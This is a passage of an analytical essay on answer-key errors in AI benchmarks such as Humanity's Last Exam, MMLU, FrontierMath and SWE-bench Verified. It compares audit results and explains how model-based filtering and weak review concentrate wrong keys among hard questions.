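| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 29.94 | 7.78 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 38.04 | 9.95 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 48.2% | 33.96 | 8.80 | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 34.82 | 9.06 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 30.13 | 7.85 | 26% |
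| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 39.58 | 11.50 | 29% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.2% | 48.5% | 34.28 | 8.20 | 24% |

The results for five of the seven models imply the same share, although their scores differ widely. This supports the assumption that the rest of the set stayed the same. DeepSeek's and Qwen's results imply slightly different shares from the other five, possibly because of errors in the paper. The gains in its text differ slightly from those in its table for every model except GPT-5.2. For example, DeepSeek's full-set gain is 10.79 in the text and 11.50 in the table. The text's figures give a share between 25% and 27% for all seven models. The table also has identical original scores for Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. The paper mentions results for eight models, but the table has only seven. These discrepancies do not change the estimate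 much, but the decimals are not very reliable.

About 86% of HLE is text-only, so 26% of the text-only questions is about 560. If images are as common among the revised questions as in the rest of HLE, about 980 of the 1,143 revised questions are text-only, and roughly four in ten of those 980 had changes only to the explanation.

The 26% figure includes questions where the team rewrote the wording but kept the answer, so it is not exactly a rate of wrong keys. It also excludes any faulty questions in the uncertain group, which is larger. If every uncertain question were faulty, the total would be above 50%.

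### Scores and confidence after correction

The corrections raised every model's score on the full set by about 8 to 12 points. The ranking stayed the same, with Gemini 3 Pro first and Grok 4.1 last, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied.

Zhai and colleagues take the large gains on the changed questions as evidence that many apparent model errors were really faults in HLE. That is probably right, but the size of the gains is suspicious. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the changed questions after correction, while its score on the unchanged questions, with $f = 0.26$, works out to about 24%. The gap for GPT-5.2 is smaller, at 52% against about 40%.

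The questions with wrong keys may have been easier than the rest once someone corrected the answer. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain group, where faulty keys may still be lowering scores. Another possibility is that the corrections favour answers that AI models tend to give. Models helped to identify suspect questions and could propose new answers, so experts were more likely to recheck a key that differed from the models' answers than one that matched them. If an expert then accepted a plausible but wrong answer from a model, other models that made the same mistake would gain a point. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk, but the scores can't show how often it happened.

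Correcting the keys also made the models look less overconfident. On HLE, each model gives a confidence level with its answer, and *calibration error* measures the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are right. On the changed questions, calibration error fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2, from 70 to 28 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 83 to 47 for Grok 4.1. On the full set, it fell by about 10 points for each of these models.

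The fall in calibration error mostly follows from the rise in accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of ten answers and nine are right, but four of those nine questions have wrong keys. Its measured accuracy is 50%, so it looks overconfident by 40 points. Correcting the keys raises its accuracy to 90% and closes the gap, although the model's answers and confidence haven't changed. The fall in calibration error therefore isn't independent evidence that the corrections were right. Any new keys that matched an overconfident model's answers more often would have had a similar effect.

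The paper also found that the models' average confidence on questions with faulty wording rose by 2 to 11 points after repair. Confidence does not depend on the answer key, so this rise is better evidence that the new wording was clearer, though a clear question can still have a wrong answer in the key.

Alibaba develops AI models, so it may have an interest in how they score on HLE. The results show no obvious favouritism, because Qwen3-Max gained less on the full set than most of its competitors. FutureHouse also has an interest, since its audit relied on the kind of tool it builds, and so does the HLE team, which was defending its own work. Because none of the three large audits came from a wholly disinterested party, comparing them on similar material is more useful.

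### Comparing the counts

The audits are most comparable in biology. FutureHouse found contradicting evidence for 29% of the biology and chemistry answers. Zhai and colleagues rejected the answers to 38% of the biology and medicine questions they had not confirmed. If those questions make up 73% of the subject, as they do of HLE as a whole, the rejected answers are about 28% of the total for biology and medicine. The HLE team's figure for biology, chemistry and health is 18% or 25%, depending on how many experts must object. The audits covered overlapping but different questions, so the close match between 28% and 29% is partly luck, but the range of 18% to 29% is still far narrower than 15% to 73%.

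A smaller check, limited to physics, found a lower error rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how AI systems reason, closely reviewed 99 of HLE's text-only, exact-answer physics questions. It judged the keyed answer incorrect or physically impossible in 16 cases, which were reported to the organisers. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with the HLE team's 15.4% and, less closely, with a rate above 20%.

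| Auditor | Questions examined | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only biology and chemistry questions | Peer-reviewed research directly contradicts the answer | 29%, with about 20% more "nuanced" |
| Phan and colleagues | 200 questions from the whole set, after an earlier round of 200 | Experts still disagree with the answer after the author's rebuttal | 15.4% |
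| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health questions | Disagreement remains after review by several experts | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | The same biology, chemistry and health questions | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | The team did not confirm the question in its original form | 73% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Text-only questions | The team changed the wording or the keyed answer | About 26%, inferred from model scores |
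| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 text-only, exact-answer physics questions | The answer is incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |

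## Whether errors rise with difficulty

Experts who re-checked a sample of MMLU found faults in about 6.5% of its questions. HLE is much harder, and most estimates of its error rate are between 15% and 29%. The comparison suggests that errors become more common as questions get harder. This is difficult to test, because the usual measures of difficulty depend on the answer key, and a wrong key can make an easy question look hard.

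### Three senses of difficulty

*Model difficulty* is how often AI models miss the keyed answer, and *expert difficulty* is how often qualified people miss it. *Assigned difficulty* is the level the author or organisers gave a question in advance, such as "high school" or "research level", or the effort they expected it to take.

A wrong answer key can make an easy question look hard. Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and the key lists Lyon. Every model and every expert answers Paris and is marked wrong, so the question ranks among the hardest by both model difficulty and expert difficulty, even though its assigned level is easy. Sorting questions by how often models or experts miss them will therefore place many wrong keys among the "hard" ones, whether or not difficult questions are more likely to have them.

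The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong key. Suppose a model gives the keyed answer to a share $p$ of the questions with a right key and a share $q$ of those with a wrong key. Among the questions that the model misses, the share with a wrong key is

$$\frac{e(1-q)}{e(1-q)+(1-e)(1-p)}.$$

The table below assumes that 10% of keys are wrong, that the wrong ones are spread at random over easy and hard questions, and that the model's answer matches a wrong key 10% of the time.

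| Model's accuracy on sound questions ($p$) | Wrong keys among the questions it misses | Wrong keys among the questions it gets "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 67% | 1% |

Answer-key errors appear to cluster in the hard questions in every row, although they are unrelated to difficulty. The apparent clustering gets stronger as models improve, because a better model misses fewer questions with correct keys but still misses most of those with wrong keys. The same formula applies to an expert validator.

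*Are We Done with MMLU?* reports faults in 57 of the 100 MMLU virology questions that its annotators checked. In 33 of these the key was wrong, often on a fairly simple question such as what a pandemic is. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology as published, which made the subject look hard, but they scored between 86% and 93% on the questions without faults.

Faulty questions aren't always harder for models. In professional law and formal logic, models scored about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. The paper suggests that the models may have memorised the published keys during training. A simpler explanation is that most of the faulty questions in these two subjects (11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in logic) had more than one correct answer, and a model that is good at the subject will still pick the keyed answer to many of these.

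### Model and expert difficulty

Fourteen experts made the annotations behind these figures, checking 100 randomly chosen questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They looked for each question's original source and, if they couldn't find it, for evidence from textbooks, government websites and similar authorities. Weighting the subjects by size gave an estimate that 6.49% of the whole set is faulty. Only 1.42% of all questions had a wrong key when another option was right. Another 2.47% were unclear questions, and 1.54% had several correct answers. The remaining faulty questions had unclear options or no correct option.

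Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, compared these annotations with a statistical measure of model difficulty. They took the answers of 1,000 openly available models to all 14,042 MMLU test questions and fitted a model from *item response theory*, the branch of statistics that test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. It gives the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ gets a question right as

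$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty and ability share a scale, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Abilities averaged near 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. Difficulties varied more, from −5.00 to 7.12, with a standard deviation of 2.24.

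Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 questions to the experts' annotations. (The experts checked only 5,700, so some annotations probably matched several questions with the same text.) The experts had found fault with 374 of the matched questions. These had a mean difficulty of +1.86, against −0.10 for the others, a gap of almost 0.9 standard deviations. With $a = 1$, a model of average ability would have a 13% chance of being marked correct on a question of difficulty +1.86 and a 52% chance on one of difficulty −0.10. Random guessing on a four-option question gives 25%, and one way to score below that is to choose the right answer when the key lists a different one.

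Paquin and Jain do not present this as evidence that errors rise with difficulty, although it looks like strong evidence. They say the gap is what one would expect from incorrect keys. They were studying whether MMLU measures one ability or several, and used the annotations to make sure that faulty questions didn't cause their results.

The statistical model may also exaggerate the gap. If a key is wrong, strong models should do worse than weak ones, because weak models sometimes guess the keyed option while strong ones choose the true answer. Paquin and Jain's statistical model can't represent this pattern because it requires $a$ to be positive. Its closest fit is a very small $a$, which makes ability almost irrelevant but raises the difficulty $b$. If an average model has a 25% chance of matching the key, $b = 1.1/a$, which is 1.1 when $a = 1$ and 5.5 when $a = 0.2$. Some of the faulty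 questions may therefore have a high difficulty mostly because the formula fits them badly.

Many of the faulty questions were not hard. Paquin and Jain's test statistic for the gap ($t = 12.08$) implies that the difficulties of the faulty questions had a standard deviation of about 3. If those difficulties followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the faulty questions were easier than the average unfaulted question. This makes sense because the 374 faulty questions include ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers, and models can often match the answer key on these.

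Expert difficulty is even harder to use as evidence, because auditors often use the same expert answers to measure both difficulty and error. If both of GPQA's expert validators miss the keyed answer, the question counts as very hard and its key becomes suspect. The two measures will therefore rise together even if harder questions don't have more key errors. To separate them, someone has to establish the right answer independently, and few people can do that for the hardest questions.

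### Assigned levels in MMLU

Assigned difficulty avoids the circularity because a wrong key doesn't change the level a question came from. Many of MMLU's subjects have a level in their names, such as "high school physics" or "professional medicine". The experts checked the same number of questions in each subject under the same instructions, so adding up their published counts by level gives a rough test.

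| Level in the subject's name | Questions checked | Faulty | Rate | Wrong keys only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 2 |
| High school | 1,400 | 31 | 2.2% | 10 |
| College | 600 | 35 | 5.8% | 23 |
| College, without chemistry | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 2 |
| Professional | 400 | 29 | 7.3% | 4 |
| Professional, without law | 300 | 11 | 3.7% | 2 |

The rate appears to rise from high school to college to professional questions, but college chemistry and professional law account for most of the rise. College chemistry had 25 faulty questions, 21 of them with wrong keys. Some of these errors arose when MMLU's makers copied questions from their sources. A question that ran over several lines could be split so that part of it became option A and the original option D disappeared. Other keys didn't match the answer in the source, for no known reason. In professional law, most of the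 faulty questions had several correct answers, probably because they didn't say which jurisdiction's law applied.

Dropping the worst subject after seeing the results favors the higher levels. Doing the same for high school would remove European history, which had 9 faulty questions, and lower the error rate to 1.7%. But subjects that appear at both the high-school and college levels show no consistent rise either. From high school to college, the number of faulty questions per 100 fell from 5 to 2 in biology and from 3 to 0 in physics, rose from 0 to 3 in computer science and from 1 to 25 in chemistry, and stayed at 1 in mathematics. How each subject's questions were collected seems to have affected the number of errors more than their level did.

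The experts may have missed more errors at the higher levels. Their instructions allowed them to mark a question as needing more expertise, but the published counts class every question as either sound or faulty. If the experts passed the questions they could not settle, the college and professional rates are more likely than the high-school rate to be too low. MMLU's hardest questions are also well below research level, so its error rates are weak evidence about sets like HLE.

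### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath includes much harder problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Some Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The higher tier also appears to be harder for models. On the original version of the set, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and about 10% on Tier 4.

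In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath Tier 4 after an audit of all the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of problems Epoch AI corrected or removed.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the original version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 (41%) | 12 (24%) |
| Removed | 5 (1.7%) | 7 (14%) |
| Corrected or removed | 128 (42.7%) | 19 (38%) |

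Altogether, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) had errors. The rate was slightly lower in Tier 4 than in the easier tiers, the opposite of what we would expect if errors rose with difficulty.

Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so chance could hide a real difference. If they are a random sample of the problems that such authors might write, the 95% interval for the error rate is roughly 26% to 52%, so the true rate could be well below that of the easier tiers or somewhat above it. The count also leaves out earlier repairs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records fixes to two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one for a faulty problem statement and one for a fault in the grading program. If neither is among the 19, the Tier 4 total becomes 21 of 50, or 42%, and the difference between the tiers nearly disappears, unless the easier tiers also had many earlier repairs.

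Mathematicians may also have written the Tier 4 problems more carefully. In 2025 Epoch AI brought several dozen mathematicians together for a two-day symposium to finish the tier. Each participant had to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research, work on it with colleagues in nearby fields, and submit it to a panel of judges. Working with other experts should catch some mistakes. However, the colleagues' task was to make the problems more resistant to AI, not to check the answers, and last-minute changes can introduce new errors.

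Another possibility is that the auditors missed more errors in Tier 4. Only a few specialists may be able to spot a mistake in a research-level argument, and only after days of work. If auditors found 95% of the faults in the easier tiers but 75% of those in Tier 4, the true rates would be about 45% and 51%. These detection rates are invented, but they show that a moderate rise could be missing from the published counts. Even errors in public problems can go uncorrected for a long time. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems, in a set dated February 2025, had a misstatement that Epoch AI did not fix until January 2026. Several models had been correctly solving the problem as written.

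The tiers differ most clearly in removals. Epoch AI removed 37% of the faulty problems in Tier 4 and 4% of those in the easier tiers. If the 12 removed problems had been spread at random over the whole set, the chance of 7 or more being in Tier 4 would have been less than 1 in 2,000. Presumably Epoch AI removed the problems it could not repair, so faults in research-level problems may be more serious. A wrong final calculation is easy to correct, but a problem that relies on a false lemma may have no usable answer. Epoch AI could equally have removed problems because the author was unavailable and nobody else could repair them. It does not say what was wrong with the corrected or removed problems, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

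Another weakness of the comparison is that the published totals combine Tiers 1 to 3, which cover a wide range of difficulty. Separate counts for each tier would show whether errors rose between undergraduate and graduate problems and then levelled off.

### From 5% to 42%

Epoch AI's estimates of FrontierMath's error rate changed enormously in nineteen months.

| Date | Basis | Share of problems |
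|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Errors found in second reviews of a random subsample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Estimate from the original release, as quoted later | 7% |
| October 2025 | Known errors still uncorrected | 2% |
| October 2025 | Deliberately cautious assumption | 10% |
| May 2026 | Fatal errors flagged in an AI-assisted review | About 33% |
| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

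The first figure comes from Besiroglu and colleagues, who thought it was comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks. The three October figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). The 7% estimate covered fatal ambiguities as well as faults in the answer key or the program that checks answers. In May, when the AI-assisted review had flagged about a third of the problems, Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were valid but would complete a human review before publishing new scores. The final count was higher than the number of flags.

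The early second reviews were much less thorough than they seemed. If 42% of the problems had faults in 2024 and second reviewers found faults in only 5%, they caught about one faulty problem in eight. This figure is rough because the set was still growing and Tier 4 did not yet exist. But problems don't gain faults by staying in the set, so most of the increase from 5% to 42% must come from closer checking or a broader idea of what needs correcting. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the faults "small but critical errors". Such errors are easy to overlook in a long solution but still change an exact numerical answer.

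According to the same newsletter, all scores rose on the corrected set, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, came first with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The research-level problems in Tier 4 were by then no harder for the best model than the rest, so even on a corrected set, a problem's assigned difficulty can differ from its difficulty for models.

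The revision also casts doubt on an earlier estimate of how much mathematics was beyond AI systems. In October 2025 Epoch AI counted the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that any model had solved in any run, and got 57%. It estimated that further attempts might raise this to 70% and, after allowing 10% for errors, concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. Much of that 20% probably consisted of problems with errors, because the June audit left only 57% of the problems in these tiers unchanged, the same share that models had solved by October. The solved and unchanged problems were surely not all the same ones, since some faults would have left the keyed answer obtainable.

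Epoch AI tried to check its conclusion by drawing ten problems that no model had ever solved and running GPT-5 another 100 times on each. None of its answers matched the answer key. This would happen if the problems were too hard for GPT-5, but also if GPT-5 found the right answer every time and the key was wrong.

### Comparing one set with another

Headline error rates are weak evidence that errors rise with difficulty, because they also depend on how closely each set was audited. The rates rise steeply from MMLU (6.5%) to HLE (15% or more) to FrontierMath (42%), but closer auditing moved FrontierMath's estimate from 5% to 42%, which is more than the gap between MMLU and FrontierMath. In November 2024, when both sets had received only ordinary human checks, FrontierMath's estimate was slightly lower than MMLU's, even though its problems were much harder.

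MMLU's 14 annotators reviewed about 400 questions each on average, mostly by checking answers against published sources. A review that reworked every question with the help of 2026 models might find more errors. The benchmarks' figures also define errors differently. MMLU's figure includes questions with unclear wording, even where the keyed answer is the best option. HLE's lowest figure counts objections that survived a discussion with the question's author. FrontierMath's figure counts problems that needed correction or removal. A small slip makes an exact answer of many digits wrong, but may still lead to the right option in a multiple-choice question.

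A small comparison within statistics suggests the opposite, since the only errors were in the easiest exam. *Beyond Accuracy*, which tested 15 models on several statistics exams, checked the multiple-choice keys and found 2 wrong out of 25 in a high-school exam, none out of 40 in an introductory college test and none out of 8 in an exam for first-year doctoral students. The doctoral exam is too small to mean much, because even at the high-school exam's 8% error rate, eight questions would contain no errors about half the time. One of the researchers had written the doctoral exam, so the check was not independent.

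The check was also circular, because the researchers reviewed a key only if at most one of the 15 models had given the keyed answer. They would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched. This method can find errors only in questions that appear hard for models, so it can't show whether errors are more common in those questions than in others.

### A test without the circularity

A fair test would fix each question's difficulty before anyone wrote the key. Specialists could assign a level based on the training the question requires and the number of steps they expect, without seeing an answer or any model's results. Ideally, the same authors would write questions at every level, in the same format and with the same checks before admission. Otherwise, a difference in error rates could reflect careless authors or, as in MMLU's chemistry questions, careless copying.

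A computer can also estimate difficulty from a question's wording. Paquin and Jain calculated nine features of the wording, including how many steps of reasoning the text seems to require, how rare its words are and how much of it consists of names. These features don't depend on the answer key, so a wrong key can't distort them. However, they explained only 3.6% of the variation in model difficulty across MMLU. Wrong keys do distort the measure of model difficulty, but even so, the features are too weak to sort questions into easy and hard.

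Another option is to correct the keys and then measure again how hard the questions are for models. But if the new keys are biased towards the answers that models tend to give, as they may be in the corrected HLE, the corrected questions will look easier than they are.

Auditors would have to detect errors equally well at every difficulty level. Giving them equal time wouldn't ensure this, because an hour that is enough to settle a high-school question may only be enough to understand a research-level one. Planting known errors at each level and counting how many the auditors find could measure their detection rate. If they find faults in 10% of easy questions and catch 90% of the planted errors, the estimated error rate is $0.10/0.90 \approx 11\%$. If they find faults in 10% of hard questions but catch only 40% of the planted errors, the estimate is $0.10/0.40 = 25\%$. The planted errors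 would have to resemble real ones, and other experts would have to confirm each reported fault, since false alarms would inflate both estimates.

The samples would also need to be larger than FrontierMath's top tier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% at the usual level of statistical significance, auditors would need about 200 questions at each difficulty level, or more if they missed some errors.

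## Why hard questions collect errors

There are reasons to expect many errors in question sets that experts write to be as hard as possible, even if errors don't become steadily more common as difficulty increases. Organisers often admit a question only if AI models fail it, and a wrong key makes correct answers look like failures. Long solutions give authors more chances to make mistakes and are harder for reviewers to check. Some questions also cover topics that only a few people have studied or that remain unsettled in their field.

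### Selection by failure

A model filter rejects a question as too easy when the models' answers match the key. If the key is wrong, models that solve the problem give a different answer, so the question passes as hard. The filter can't distinguish an easy question with a wrong key from a hard question with a right one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let $w$ be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, $a$ the share of those that pass the filter, and $b$ the share of soundly keyed questions that pass. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is

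$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{pass})} = \frac{aw}{aw+b(1-w)}.$$

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of wrong keys to sound ones:

$$\text{odds after the filter} = \frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

For HLE, Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to get a question past the filter, and about 13,000 succeeded. Suppose that 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed. These 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 before any human review. The other 9,500 would have come from the 66,500 attempts with correct keys, so only one in seven of those would have passed. The filter would therefore have multiplied the odds of a wrong key by seven, from 1:19 to 7:19.

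The 5% starting rate is an assumption, and the rate after the filter is proportional to it. Starting at 1% would give 5%, and starting at 10% would give 54%.

A stronger filter makes the problem worse. The table below follows 10,000 submissions, 5% of them with wrong keys that always pass.

| Soundly keyed questions that the models solve | Sound questions admitted | Wrong keys admitted | Share of wrong keys |
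|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,600 | 500 | 6% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 86% (the HLE example) | 1,357 | 500 | 27% |
| 95% | 475 | 500 | 51% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

The number of wrong keys is the same in every row, but filtering with better models removes more of the sound questions. The share of wrong keys rises as a result, by an amount that depends on how many submissions are too easy. If contributors sent only questions the models could not answer, the filter would reject few of them and the share would hardly change. Organisers who repeat HLE's procedure with much stronger models will therefore collect a larger share of errors, unless contributors also send much harder questions.

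One reason the 27% could be too high is that an attempt isn't always a new question. Phan and colleagues encouraged question writers to modify a question, for example by changing the number of options, if a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. If the 70,000 attempts covered only 35,000 different questions and 5% of those had wrong keys, the wrong keys would make up 13% of the 13,000. But revising a question can also make its key wrong. The models then appear to fail, so a writer who is revising until they fail will stop there and keep the wrong key.

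A model may also make the same mistake as the author. Six models attempted each text-only question and four attempted each question with images, and one match with the author's answer was enough to reject an exact-answer question. If some model shared the author's mistake in 20% of the wrongly keyed attempts, 2,800 would pass instead of 3,500, and their share would fall to 22%. The filter would then remove the most common mistakes and leave the more unusual ones.

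HLE's human reviewers could have caught some of these errors, but their instructions gave them little reason to suspect the answer key. Reviewers could accept a question below graduate level if the model had failed it, although failure on an easy question is a good reason to recheck the key. The instructions did tell them to check that the model's answer was really wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer.

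GPQA shows that a set can select for difficulty without collecting so many errors. It was also meant to contain questions that people would fail, but a question entered the Diamond subset only if experts could reach the keyed answer. Suppose an expert gives the keyed answer to 80% of correctly keyed questions and, by guessing, to 25% of wrongly keyed ones. Ignoring the exception for an expert who made a clear mistake, both experts agree with the key on 64% of the correctly keyed questions and 6% of the wrongly keyed ones. Requiring both to agree therefore cuts the odds of a wrong key by a factor of about ten, so even a starting error rate of 25% would drop to about 3%. Selecting questions that non-experts fail raises those odds by much less, because non-experts gave the keyed answer only 34% of the time and so would usually fail whether the key was right or wrong.

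These inputs are guesses, but the two procedures do differ. HLE's did not require anyone to reproduce the keyed answer before a question was added to the set.

### Longer solutions

An author who makes a mistake anywhere in a solution may end up with the wrong key. If each step has an independent chance $s$ of an error that changes the final answer, the chance of a wrong key after $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

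With an error rate of $s = 1\%$ per step, a 5-step solution gives a wrong key 4.9% of the time, and a 30-step solution does so 26% of the time. To bring the longer solution's risk down to 4.9%, the author would have to make about one-sixth as many mistakes per step. The 1% is an illustration, since an expert's real error rate depends on the subject and on how carefully they work.

A mistake in a solution doesn't always change the final answer. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert errors into worked solutions to university-level problems, mostly in mathematics and science, then checked and revised the results by hand. In 4 of the 95 solutions they kept, the final answer was still correct. This suggests that most errors change the answer, but the researchers had asked for errors that led to a wrong answer, so ordinary mistakes may do so less often. Many people who wrote HLE's mathematics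 questions apparently gave a faulty explanation for a correct answer.

The formula also assumes that authors never check their own work. An author can test the result on a small case, calculate it numerically or derive it by a second method. Such a check covers all the steps at once. If it catches 80% of wrong answers and the author corrects them, the 26% falls to about 5%. An author with a good independent check can therefore write a long problem as safely as a short one.

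Some hard questions have short solutions. One of HLE's sample questions asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The question is hard because few people have studied the anatomy, but someone who knows it can answer in one step. A chemistry sample asks for the types of reaction in a three-step sequence. Long solutions are a more plausible cause of errors in research mathematics, where a single calculation can run for pages, than in much of HLE.

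### Weaker checking

Reviewers remove some of the wrong keys that authors submit. If a share $w$ of keys is wrong and reviewers catch and remove a share $d$ of those, the wrong keys that remain are $w(1-d)$ of the original questions. The set has also shrunk to $1-wd$ of its original size, so the remaining error rate is

$$\frac{w(1-d)}{1-wd}.$$

| Wrong keys before review | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 30% |
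|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4% |
| 25% | 6% | 19% |

An easy set might start with few errors, and reviewers might recognise most of them, leaving 1% of answers wrong. A hard set might start with more errors, and reviewers might recognise few of them, leaving 19% wrong. The higher starting rate alone would raise the easy set's remaining error rate to 6%, and weaker review alone would raise it to 4%, so neither accounts for the whole difference.

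HLE's review was probably closer to the right-hand column. Reviewers worked under the five-minute rule and could let an answer pass if they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If they weren't convinced, they could mark the question "unsure". The organisers recognised the limitation and, after the first release, offered rewards to people who reported major errors.

Most of the money went to writing questions. HLE had a prize fund of \$500,000, with \$5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and \$500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. To qualify, an author first had to write a question that the models failed. These rewards attract experts, but they also give authors a reason to submit a question quickly once the models fail it, when they should be asking whether the answer key is right. The organisers chose the prizewinners on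 quality, though, so a careless author would not expect the largest prizes.

GPQA cost about \$120,000 to produce, not counting David Rein's salary. Each question took roughly two hours and cost almost \$200. HLE's prize fund works out to about the same amount, \$200 for each of its 2,500 public questions, but a quarter of the time spent on GPQA went to expert validation. Another quarter went to writing, and half went to finding out whether non-experts could answer. Even in GPQA, people spent twice as long testing whether a question was hard as experts spent checking its key.

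At GPQA's rates, two expert validations for each of the 13,000 questions that passed HLE's filter would have cost about \$650,000, more than the prize fund. Validating only the 2,500 public questions would have cost about \$125,000. Experts would also have been hard to recruit, because people with deep expertise usually have good jobs and little need for extra income, and HLE would have needed them in over a hundred subjects. Fifteen minutes is also far too short to check a problem that takes a specialist days.

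The audits allow a rough estimate of how well HLE's checks worked. Suppose 27% of the questions had wrong keys after the filter and 15.4% had them in the public set, which is the team's own estimate of expert disagreement. The odds of a wrong key then fell by about half, meaning that a question with a wrong key was about half as likely as a sound one to reach the public set. This estimate depends on the assumed 5% starting rate and treats every disagreement as an error. It also credits the reviewers with corrections that the team made after its first audit.

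The hard sets GPQA and FrontierMath got more review than the easier MMLU. MMLU copied many questions from existing sources, while GPQA's experts spent half an hour on each question and mathematicians reviewed FrontierMath's problems. But the work needed to catch an error may rise faster with difficulty than the work reviewers do. FrontierMath's earliest second reviews seem to have caught only about one faulty problem in eight, even though the reviewers were well qualified.

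### Questions at the edge of what is known

For HLE questions based on unpublished research, other experts have only the author's word that the key is right. A key can also become wrong as knowledge changes. HLE's instructions suggest adding "as of 2024" to questions about law, so that a later change in the law doesn't affect the answer. Scholarship is harder to date this way. One sample question asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm according to "the latest research" on one historical pronunciation, and names four scholars. Naming them rules out answers based on other schools of thought, but in a few years a reader could find newer work by the same scholars that supports a different list. The four might also disagree with one another about some syllables.

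The limits of expert knowledge explain fewer of the known errors than one might expect. Many of the errors that auditors describe concern settled matters, such as when staff must use an opened drug ampule or where a nerve originates. Easier questions contain similar errors. Truong and colleagues found that many keys in one of the benchmarks they examined treated depreciation or percentage growth as the same amount in every period, although compound growth is well understood.

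FrontierMath is a stronger counterexample. The answer to a mathematical problem can follow from its definitions even when the problem is new to everyone but its author, yet 42% of the original FrontierMath problems had faults. In HLE, answers in biology, chemistry and health depend on experiments and clinical practice, but the team's disagreement rate for those subjects was only slightly higher than for the whole set, and the difference could be due to chance. Unsettled knowledge may still matter a great deal for particular questions, but it can't be the main reason for errors in mathematics.

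### The questions that strong models still miss

As models improve after the questions are released, those with wrong answer keys make up a growing share of the ones the models miss. The formula for the model filter applies here too, with "missing a question" in place of "passing the filter."

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, shows how large the share can become. Each task comes from a real report of a software fault or missing feature. A model reads the report and changes the code, then a program runs tests the model hasn't seen. The change counts as correct only if it passes every test, so the tests serve as the answer key. Tests that reject a change that does everything the report asks for contain an answer-key error, because the solution that passes is not the only defensible one.

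OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task requires a program to read type annotations, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the report, so a working solution fails if it calls the function something else. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report. The report for one such task describes a single fault, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the fault in the report and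 failed on the other two. The remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, but OpenAI did not audit the 362 that o3 solved reliably. If those were all sound, the odds of a fault were 7.5 times as high among the difficult tasks as across the whole set. Any faults among the 362 would make that factor smaller. Few of the 362 should have tests that reject correct solutions, because o3 would probably have failed those tasks.

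Before the 2024 release, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. At least one in six of the tasks they kept was still faulty.

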